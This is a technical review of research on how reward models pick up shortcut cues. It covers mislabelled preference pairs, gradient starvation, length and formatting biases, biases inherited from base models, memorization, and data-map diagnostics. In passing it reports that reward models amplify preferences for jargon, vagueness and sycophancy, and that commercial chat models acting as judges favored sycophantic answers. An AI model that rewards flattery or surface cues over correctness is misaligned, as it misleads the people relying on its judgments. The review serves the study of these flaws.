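A true conflict pair loses its influence on the weights once the model has learned enough about correctness to rank it properly. A mislabelled pair, in which the annotator picked the worse answer by mistake, gains influence as the model improves. A model that judges answers well gives such a pair a negative margin, and the more negative the margin, the harder training on the pair pushes the model toward the worse answer. If 10 percent of labels are wrong and the model favors the better answer by a margin of 3 in every pair, the mislabelled pairs account for 69 percent of the total influence on the weights.

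Such pairs are common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an error-finding tool on preference datasets and found suspect labels regardless of the annotation source. Random errors, though, partly cancel because they push in no consistent direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B with a loss designed for graded ratings. When half of the training labels were made arbitrary, the model's average score on RewardBench fell only from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. The Bradley-Terry model that *PaTaRM* (2025) trained on randomly flipped labels seems to have been more fragile. It fitted the flipped labels, and its peak performance fell steadily as more labels were flipped.

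Random errors do more damage when the network can memorize them one by one. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, says that the company's reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore limited the first stage of training to one pass, then moved on to about 350,000 higher-quality examples.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained Llama 3.2 1B reward models on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset. They measured memorization of each pair by comparing the probability of ranking it correctly when it was in the training data and when it was not. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the reward models came to favor the style of particular language models. They memorized the conflict pairs, in which this style cue favored the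 losing answer.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found high memorization for pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer, which seems to conflict with this account. They conclude that reward models waste memory on easy cases. On PRISM, the training loss included the size of each user's preference, which could explain the pattern, but the pattern also appeared on a second dataset whose loss did not include preference size. However, these pairs were not clearly easy for the model, which ranked held-out pairs hardly more accurately when the human preference was strong. The model may have given many of the strong-preference training pairs small margins at first, in which case the formula predicts strong gradients.

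### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for the loss of signal from examples that a network already gets right. They analyzed a small network trained on data in which every example of one class contains a first feature, and a share $q$ of them also contains a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable. Yet when training reaches a chosen level of confidence, the network's log-odds for an example with only the second feature are at most $q$ times its log-odds for an example with only the first. If $q$ is 10 percent and training stops at 99.99 percent confidence, the network is at most 72 percent confident about an example with only the second feature.

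They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on the altered pictures classified altered test pictures perfectly but scored 43.2 percent on the originals, worse than guessing.

In that analysis, the model learns the second feature less well because it is rare. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a broader definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form as this cross-entropy loss.

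If large margins cause starvation, a penalty on large outputs should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose color agreed with the label 80 to 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in testing. The network scored 23.7 percent on the test with ordinary training and 68.4 percent with the penalty, while a network trained on gray digits scored 73.0 percent. The penalized network had still learned the color, and used it to predict the label when color was the only cue. But its predictions from color were less confident than the ordinary network's, so the digit's shape could outweigh color. This supports the explanation, but the 68.4 percent is optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the penalty.

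*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar result for reward models. A model trained on only the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly reached zero loss and picked up surface patterns. Soft labels, which treat the chosen response as probably rather than certainly better, kept the loss above zero and significantly improved performance.

### Whether the network learns the slower feature at all

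Starvation weakens the signal for a core feature, but studies disagree about whether the network then learns the feature late or never. In an influential early paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) concluded that it never does. They built images by placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so that either half gave the label. They trained four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, and then shuffled one half across the test images. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the digits were shuffled but did not change when the vehicles were, even though one of the networks reached 95.4 percent when trained on the vehicles alone.

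These images contained no conflict examples, so the loss did not favor vehicles over digits. A second experiment did include conflict examples. Shah and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on synthetic data in which a simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time and several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95 percent of test examples right, but they scored between 98 and nearly 100 percent on the training examples. They must have memorized most of the exceptions, even though any one of the complex features would have predicted all of them correctly.

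Qiu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons learned the spurious feature first and the core feature much later. Its inputs were strings of bits. The core feature was the parity of ten bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which always determined the label. The spurious feature was the parity of four other bits, which agreed with the label on 90 percent of examples. Even at 99 percent agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. By then its neurons had separated into two groups, one for each feature.

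The two phases overlapped when Qiu and colleagues used features that a network can build step by step from easier parts. In those cases, methods that use an early checkpoint to find conflict examples, such as Just Train Twice, identified them poorly.

The spurious feature also persisted after the network had learned the core one, except at low agreement, around 60 percent, where it faded. The loss partly explains why it persisted. Suppose the core feature contributes a margin $c$ to every example, while the spurious feature adds $s$ on aligned examples and subtracts $s$ on conflict examples. When $c$ is zero, the loss is lowest at $s = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, as before. Qiu and colleagues write that the best $s$ goes to zero as $c$ grows without limit. But when their loss is minimized at a fixed, large $c$, the best $s$ is close to half its original value, because the spurious feature still makes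 the network slightly more confident on the majority of examples.

A small leftover $s$ is harmless in a classifier if the core feature always outweighs it, but in a reward model it still raises the score of any response that contains the cue. If $s$ for lists in Skywork fell to half its original value, it would be 0.32, and at $\beta = 0.1$ an ideally optimised policy would multiply the odds of a response with lists by about 25. This estimate may overstate the problem, because lists agree with the label only slightly more often than the cues that faded in the experiments.

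LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a version of the pessimistic result in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether the first two bits of a $d$-bit string differ (exclusive-or). A third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the label on all but a small share of examples. Without the shortcut, a two-layer network can learn exclusive-or in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. When the shortcut is present, after about as many steps, the network is almost always right on aligned examples and almost always wrong on conflict examples. The weight on the shortcut first grows exponentially, which increases the margin $m$ on aligned examples. This margin suppresses the growth of the exclusive-or weights by a factor of roughly $e^{-m}$.

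The proof requires the share of conflict examples to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the strings get longer, so it covers only nearly perfect shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with 100-bit strings and more conflict examples. The shortcut's weight rose too far, conflict examples pushed it back down, and several neurons then learned exclusive-or around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified one-neuron model, exclusive-or takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1 percent conflict examples as with 10 percent.

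| Study | Cue agrees with the label | Training data | Core feature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, digits and vehicles | 100% | Fixed set | Unused |
| Shah and colleagues, synthetic | 95% | Fixed set | Unused, exceptions memorized |
| Qiu and colleagues, parity | 90 to 99% | New examples at each step | Learned late, cue kept |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | Approaching 100% | New examples at each step | Suppressed |
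| LaBonte and Muthukumar, simulations | Lower | New examples at each step | Learned late, cue kept |

The conflict examples account for much of the disagreement. When there are none or almost none, little in the loss favors the core feature. When there are more, the outcome seems to depend on whether the network can memorize them. The networks that ignored a better feature at 95 percent agreement trained on a fixed set, while those that learned the core feature late saw new examples at every step, which made memorizing useless. The features also differed, so this comparison is suggestive at best. If memorization does explain the difference, a reward model trained for a single epoch should be closer to the networks that learned the core feature late. Its cues are also far weaker than any in the table.

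### Encoding a feature and using it

Shuffling half of an image tests whether a network uses that half, but not whether its activations encode the information there. Qiu and colleagues checked both by retraining only the last layer on balanced data and measuring how well the retrained layer recovered each feature. The core feature was often recoverable before the original network relied much on it, which is why last-layer retraining can work as a correction.

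For the digit-and-vehicle images, the best evidence comes from a thesis by Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. An ordinary four-layer network again ignored the vehicles. A network trained with Muon also ignored them, even though Muon takes larger steps in weak directions. Yunis then repeatedly retrained the network from new random weights, each time blocking the three strongest directions in every weight matrix from each earlier round. In later rounds, swapping cars for trucks caused errors on 60 percent or more of the images.

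This shows that the network could learn about vehicles once the digits became hard to use, but each round started from new weights, so the first network may not have encoded the vehicles. A linear probe on the middle layers could tell cars from trucks with 65.1 percent accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3 percent in networks from late rounds. The early figure is above chance, but Yunis notes that the probe had nearly the capacity of the network itself, so it may have learned much of the distinction on its own. The difference between the two figures is barely larger than the uncertainty in the late one. The early networks clearly did not use the vehicles, and they may have encoded them only weakly.

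The strength with which a network encodes a feature is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature and a hard one separately, so that both mattered equally. The networks learned both almost perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A researcher who examined only the largest directions of variation in a reward model might therefore find length and miss correctness, even if the score depended on both.

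### Where in the network the shortcut forms

If separate neurons carry the cue and the core feature, a developer might hope to find the cue in one layer and remove it there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this idea on four image architectures, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, such as a small watermark that matched the class. The copies shared some of their blocks, which learned from only one of the two kinds of image. Tsoy and Konstantinov varied which blocks were shared to measure how much each part of the network added to the error on clean test images.

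Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, which made the layers above them more likely to rely on it. Late blocks mostly lost the core feature, and retraining the remaining layers on clean images did not fully bring it back. No single block explained the whole effect. The blocks' individual contributions to encoding usually added up to more than 100 percent, while their contributions to forgetting usually added up to less than 100 percent, so the blocks must act together.

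The main experiments started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which are more like reward models than networks trained from scratch are. But the shortcuts matched the class in at least 15 of every 16 images, making them much stronger than any known cue in preference data. If a reward model also loses information about correctness in its later layers, a new head alone could not restore it. The dataset and the architecture mainly determined which blocks encoded the shortcut, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement on the reward model before deciding which layers to freeze or retrain.

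## What comes from the base model and what preference training adds

Preference training could create a reward model's reliance on a cue, or it could build on a bias that the base model already had. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare reward models trained on the same preference data from different base models, or on different preference data from the same base model.

### Inherited values in Llama and Gemma reward models

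Christian and colleagues tested reward models built on different base models. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score individual words as answers. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

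Across ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma model's ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

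Those ten models came from several developers and differed in more than their base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained two reward models of their own, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and one from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They trained both for two passes over the same 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, with identical settings. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 16,000 pairs, and scored the full vocabulary with each one.

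The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. Llama came to score communion words such as "marriages" higher and agency words such as "decision" lower, while Gemma did the opposite. The gap never closed, and the ranks of both word groups stabilized about a third of the way through training, before the models had finished their first pass over the data.

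More preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of these models on about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from another dataset, Unified Feedback. It took roughly 100,000 to close the gap. The larger runs also had more training steps, so longer training may explain some of the effect. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that new preference pairs matter more than repeated ones, although a falling learning rate could also have caused the plateau.

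The figure of 100,000 does not apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more than the one built on Gemma. Its gap with the other models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and if anything widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of the Generalizable Reward Model, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This reward model keeps the base model's language head, and its training adds a penalty that preserves its ability to generate text. This method plausibly preserves the base model's values too, but there was no unregularized model trained on as much data for comparison.

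Even where the gap between the two models closed, their similar rankings do not show that either bias was gone, because nobody had established how highly a good reward model should rank "freedom" against "love".

### Does the same hold for length and formatting?

Christian and colleagues tested only values, expressed in single words, and a preference for length may behave differently. Most preference pairs differ in length, but few bear on whether freedom is better than love, so preference data should affect an inherited length preference much more directly. Annotators tend to choose the longer answer, so the data might well strengthen that preference.

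A second limit is that the checkpoints are too far apart to show how fast the gap formed. A new reward head normally starts from random weights, so an untrained reward model has no meaningful ranking of words, and the gap at step 1,000 cannot simply be the base model's word probabilities carried over. Training on the first 16,000 pairs must have turned differences in the base models' activations into differences in reward.

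The best evidence on formatting comes from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They built a baseline dataset from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained bold text or a list. They trained a reward model on the rest, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then tested it on 200 pairs of answers for each format. The answers in each pair were identical except that only one had the formatting, so a model with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time.

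The baseline model chose the bold version 57.5 percent of the time. No training example contained bold text, so this preference might come from the base model. The evidence is weak because, with 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which puts the result only two standard errors above chance. The model chose the version with lists 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The result for lists is more informative because Llama 3 8B Instruct itself writes many lists. A base model's writing habits evidently don't have to become a reward model's preferences. For values, however, Christian and colleagues found that the base model's word probabilities and the reward model's scores were correlated.

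### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer used bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a separate model for each format.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
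| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 percent is around 500 added pairs, or roughly one per training step with batches of 128. For lists, one added pair every five or six steps was enough to move the win rate by 20 points.

The experiment shows how quickly a reward model picks up a cue when there is no evidence against it. Apart from the added pairs, the data contained no bold text or lists, so the cue agreed with the label every time it appeared. In Skywork, by contrast, the answer without a list wins about a third of the pairs that differ in structure. The result therefore does not mean that 1 percent of any dataset can decide what a reward model prefers.

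### Why a feature already in the base model needs few updates

For a linear head on fixed activations, a feature's kernel strength is $|d|^2$, where $d$ is the vector by which the feature shifts the final activation. The two answers in an added pair differ only in the bold text. With learning rate $\eta$, and while the margin is still close to zero, $k$ such pairs therefore raise the margin of bold over plain text by about

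$$\frac{k\,\eta\,|d|^2}{2}$$

A feature that shifts the activations twice as far needs a quarter as many pairs to learn. If the base model does not encode a feature, $d$ is zero and the head cannot use it. Training must first build the feature in the layers below, which is slower than fitting the head.

The calculation treats the layers below the head as fixed, but Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, let both layers of a diagonal linear network learn. In this simple network, each feature has its own hidden and output weights, and the features do not mix. Pretraining enlarges the hidden weights of the features it uses. Fine-tuning then starts with new output weights, much as preference training starts with a new head.

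Many settings of the weights may fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient descent selects the one with the lowest total cost, where each feature has its own price. For a small coefficient $z$, their cost function is approximately

$$\frac{z^2}{2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, $c$ is the overall size of the initial weights, $\lambda$ compares the initial sizes of the two layers, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new output weights. A larger $\beta$ increases $\kappa$ and lowers the penalty. With $c = 0.1$, equal layers and a negligible $\gamma$, the penalty for a feature with a pretraining coefficient of 1 is about 5.5 times smaller than for an unused one. The difference almost disappears if $c$ is 10 or if $\gamma$ is large.

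A feature from pretraining has an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the initialization. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialization choices had effects in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. They did not test reward models. Their base models encode both length and a good deal about correctness, so the outcome depends on which of the two is easier to use.

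Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned language model will use a feature. One is extractability, or how easily a classifier can read the feature from the pretrained model's representations. The other is the evidence in the fine-tuning data for relying on that feature rather than a competing one. A model may rely on a weak predictor instead of a strong one because the weak one is easier to extract.

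*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a GPT-2 policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone if the prompt contained a target feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to the rating. Most training prompts had both features or neither. A share $p$ had only the spurious feature, which gave the policy evidence against relying on it.

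Cruz and colleagues measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to encode a feature's labels using the model's representations. When $p$ was zero, the training data could not distinguish the two features, and the policy tended to use the target feature if it was relatively easy to extract and the spurious feature if it was not.

The policy needed more counterevidence when the target was harder. For prompts with only the spurious feature, it earned a high reward once $p$ reached 1 percent in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5 percent in the rating task, and 50 percent in a task based on counting whitespace. In the whitespace task, however, a high $p$ sharply reduced rewards on prompts with both features, apparently because GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. With so few examples of the target left, the policy could do reasonably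 well by ignoring it.

Success on prompts with only the spurious feature also didn't guarantee that the policy had learned the target. On prompts with only the target, which never appeared in training, more counterevidence clearly helped in the rating task but often not in the others. The experiments used one pair of features at a time, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task. A reward model has to weigh many features at once, so the percentages probably won't carry over. The ordering might, which would be bad for correctness because it is usually harder to extract than a list or a bold heading.

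Extractability depends on pretraining as well as on the kind of feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from the same period as GPT-2, on sentences that fitted both a linguistic rule and a surface rule, then tested which rule it generalized. The model learned to represent linguistic features early in pretraining, but it needed far more data before it relied on them over surface features. A stronger base model might therefore rely more on the core feature, even if a weaker one already represents it.

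### From a slight imbalance to a consistent preference

Ordinary preference data contain evidence for and against most cues, often in nearly equal amounts. In the sample of Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. Yet the reward models trained on Skywork favored jargon much more strongly than people did.

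Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs of answers to compare human judges with a reward model. For each of their five features, they computed the correlation between the amount of the feature in an answer and whether that answer won. The average correlation was −0.12 for the human judges, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for the reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data.

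Some amplification is unavoidable with this kind of measure. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the right strength for jargon as a cue. By the formula for a cue used alone, the jargon version's margin would be $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or 0.18, which gives it a 54 percent chance of winning, as in the data. But if two answers differ only in jargon, the model would score the jargon version higher every time, whereas human judges vary from one pair to the next.

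Win rates therefore show the direction of a bias better than its size, and this is also true in the experiment with bold text and lists. Even so, reinforcement learning can turn a small margin into a large change in the policy.

Consistency does not explain why the model rewarded features that people, on average, slightly disliked. For jargon, part of the reason may be that it could come with real expertise in the training data but was isolated in the edited pairs, where its correlation with human choices was lower. That explanation does not work for length, vagueness and sycophancy, whose correlations with human choices were about the same in both datasets.

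The base model is one possible source of the remainder. All four reward models in the study had the same training data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test them before preference training, so the study cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the data. They also tested three commercial chat models as judges, which preferred sycophantic answers 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people, and favored vague answers too often. Quirks of the Skywork training data are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the commercial models had preference training of their own.

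### Preference data can also weaken a cue

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful result by comparing one reward model before and after it trained on a new dataset. The study used two models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, both built on the 435-million-parameter model DeBERTa. The first had trained on three datasets of summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. The second had also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 pairs of responses about helpfulness and harmlessness.

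Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features and regressed the rewards on these labels. Each coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same. From the first model to the second, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores covered a range of about 14 points, so a change of scale does not explain these changes.

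The earlier model may have scored harmless text low because its training data rewarded doing the task, which a refusal does not do. Once the data also rewarded harmlessness, the model relied less on eloquence, though it still relied on it to some extent. This would be expected if the two features compete to explain the labels. However, the earlier model was already a reward model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a dataset, not the effect of preference training on a base model.

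The second model also agreed with more of the human choices in HH-RLHF, 74 percent compared with 57. The new data corrected the ranking of 26 percent of pairs and reversed a correct ranking in 8 percent. Another 18 percent stayed wrong, but some of the human labels for those pairs may be mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one of the two answers, they matched the human choice in only 34 percent of the pairs that stayed wrong, compared with 86 percent of those that stayed right.

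Reliance on tone also remained. When a language model rewrote a sample of the answers in ways meant to preserve their content, agreement fell from 74 to 71 percent. Among the labelled features, only changes in how positive the text sounded were clearly linked to the new errors.

### Cues that belong to one dataset

Some cues exist only because of how researchers collected a dataset. One is the style of particular language models, which Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models came to favor in PRISM. This cue is partly valid, because the reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as users did, and better models write better answers on average. But it fails whenever a weaker model gives the better reply.

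Their other dataset, Community Alignment, has no such cue because one Llama model wrote every answer. There, the reward models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people without higher education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, and concluded that the reward models memorize traces of the recruitment wave.

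That conclusion is doubtful. Each training subset contained about four-fifths of the users, including many from the second wave. If the reward models had learned a pattern those users shared, it should have helped the models predict the choices of held-out users from the same wave. Poor results on those held-out users suggest that the models instead memorized individual choices they could not otherwise predict.

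Length behaved differently from either of these. On both datasets, the reward models tended to rank a pair correctly without training on it when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but often had to train on the pair when the chosen answer was shorter. In PRISM, the pairs that needed the most memorization included some whose chosen answer was a single word. The models also had to memorize pairs in which the chosen answer was a refusal, but they readily recognized a preferred answer that complied with the request.

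These are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five of the 25 training runs. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Accuracy on held-out data is consistent with the same explanation, since it peaked after one pass, at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community Alignment, and fell to 63 and 69 percent after three. The extra passes taught the reward models more of the exceptions in their training data without improving their accuracy on new answers.

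## Data maps of training runs, and what they show about reward models

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models to find out which pairs the models had memorized. A reward model computes a margin each time it trains on a pair, so a single run also produces a record of every pair. Several methods turn such records into scores for individual examples. The best known is the data map, which *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced for text classifiers.

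### Confidence, variability and correctness

Let $p_e$ be the probability that a model gives to an example's label at the end of epoch $e$, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. Over $E$ epochs, the example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat{\mu})^2}$$

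An example's correctness is the share of epochs in which the model predicts its label. All three measures use the label in the dataset as the correct answer, even if an annotator made a mistake.

A data map plots each example by its variability and confidence. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four datasets, for five or six epochs each, and found the same three regions in every map. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability. That name is slightly misleading, because an example the model gets wrong for three epochs and then right for three also has high variability, though the model changed its prediction only once.

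Part of the map's shape follows from arithmetic. Probabilities with mean $\mu$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. Highly variable examples must therefore lie near the middle of the confidence scale.

Some regions are more useful for training than others. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense, a model trained on the most ambiguous third of the data scored 87.6 percent on a related test from another source, compared with 86.0 for one trained on all the data and 83.9 for one trained on the third with the highest confidence. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17 percent, accuracy stayed at chance until they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

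Low confidence can also reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 1 percent of the WinoGrande labels, choosing easy examples because their original labels were probably right, and retrained. Confidence on the flipped examples became low, and a simple classifier that used confidence alone could pick them out. The researchers applied this classifier to the original data and checked a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, 67 percent of the examples it flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of those it did not flag. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76 and 4 percent.

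### Forgetting, early error and area under the margin

Three similar measures come from work on image classifiers. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgot an image, meaning that it misclassified the image after classifying it correctly the previous time. On CIFAR-10, 31.3 percent of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs. Removing the least-forgotten 30 percent of the data hardly affected test accuracy. When they changed a random 20 percent of the labels, the relabelled images were among the most forgotten, and the network forgot every one of them at least once or never learned it.

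Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) wanted a score that would be available sooner. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, they used the length of the error vector, which is the network's predicted probabilities minus the label written as ones and zeros. A preference pair has only two possible outcomes, so for a reward model this length is

$$\sqrt{(1-\sigma(m))^2+(1-\sigma(m))^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma(-m)$$

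Apart from the constant, this score is the factor that scales the pair's gradient, so a pair with a high score still strongly influences training. Using error scores from a few epochs into training, the researchers discarded half of CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy. But they averaged each score over ten runs, and scores from a single run worked less well.

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the network's raw outputs to find mislabelled images. An image's margin is the output for its labelled class minus the highest output for any other class, and the area under the margin is this difference averaged over epochs. A mislabelled image tends to have a low average because similar, correctly labelled images push the network toward the true class. The researchers stop measuring at the first drop in the learning rate,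 usually about halfway through training, before the network can memorize the wrong labels.

They also needed a cutoff, because hard but correctly labelled images can have negative margins too. To set it, they gave some images the label of an invented class, a label certain to be wrong, and flagged any other image whose average margin was no higher than that of these images. This method does not carry over directly to preference pairs, which have no extra class. A developer could deliberately swap the labels of some pairs, but the swap would correct any pair that the annotator had already mislabelled.

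| Measure | When it was usable in the original study | Value after one pass over preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability | After several epochs, with similar values if training stopped early | One probability, with no spread |
| Forgetting events | Fair after 25 of 200 epochs, stable after 75 | Always zero |
| Early error | After a few epochs, averaged over ten runs | $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma(-m)$ from one margin |
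| Area under the margin | By the first drop in the learning rate | One margin |

### Two preference pairs on a data map

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for five epochs and records two pairs from epoch 2 on. The chosen answer is the longer one in pair A and the shorter one in pair B. The numbers are invented.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins in epochs 2 to 5 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | −1.5, −1.7, −1.6, −1.8 |
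| Mean margin | 2.30 | −1.65 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Mean probability of the label | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pair A is easy to learn and pair B is hard to learn, but the margins fit three explanations equally well. The reward model may favor long answers. Or it may judge quality well, in which case A's longer answer really is better and the annotator picked the wrong answer in B. A third possibility is that B's shorter answer is better for a reason too subtle for the model to detect.

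Swayamdipta and colleagues average probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Averaging margins instead, as in the second row of numbers above, gives the area under the margin. The two scales usually rank steady pairs in the same order, but a margin has no upper limit, so one very large value can dominate the average.

### Length in data maps of reward models

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues drew data maps for reward models using mean margins, which they call confidence. They built their models on Llama 7B, which is small and old by current standards. They used three datasets, which were WebGPT, labeled by people, Stack Exchange, labeled by upvotes, and RLCD, which is synthetic. For each RLCD pair, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt that encouraged helpfulness and another under a prompt that discouraged it.

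A rule that always picks the longer answer matches 55.7 percent of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6 percent in Stack Exchange and 63.1 percent in RLCD. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely than one might expect from these figures. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

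WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest tilt toward long answers, thus produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. The correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward ($0.72^2 = 0.52$). That share could be large because the length effect is strong or because the model learned little else. The second explanation seems more likely, because the WebGPT model ranked only 61.5 percent of held-out pairs correctly.

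The data maps also support this. Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs and dropped the first to reduce noise. Most pairs had mean margins near zero that hardly changed between epochs, so the models had learned little about them. These pairs fit none of the three regions, since their confidence is about 0.5 and their variability is low.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by mean margin and calculated how often the annotator had chosen the longer answer in each group. This share rose steadily with the margin. The annotator had chosen the longer answer in most pairs with large positive margins, and the shorter answer in the overwhelming majority of pairs with large negative margins. So when the models were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, whether or not the annotator had chosen it.

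### Attempts to remove the length bias

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the preference data. Balancing discards pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. Random-pair augmentation adds 25 percent more data by matching a rejected answer with a chosen answer to a different question and labelling the on-topic answer as the winner. Confidence-based truncation retrains the model on the pairs that had low mean margins in the first run, about half of the total.

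| Reward model | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Random-pair augmentation | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |
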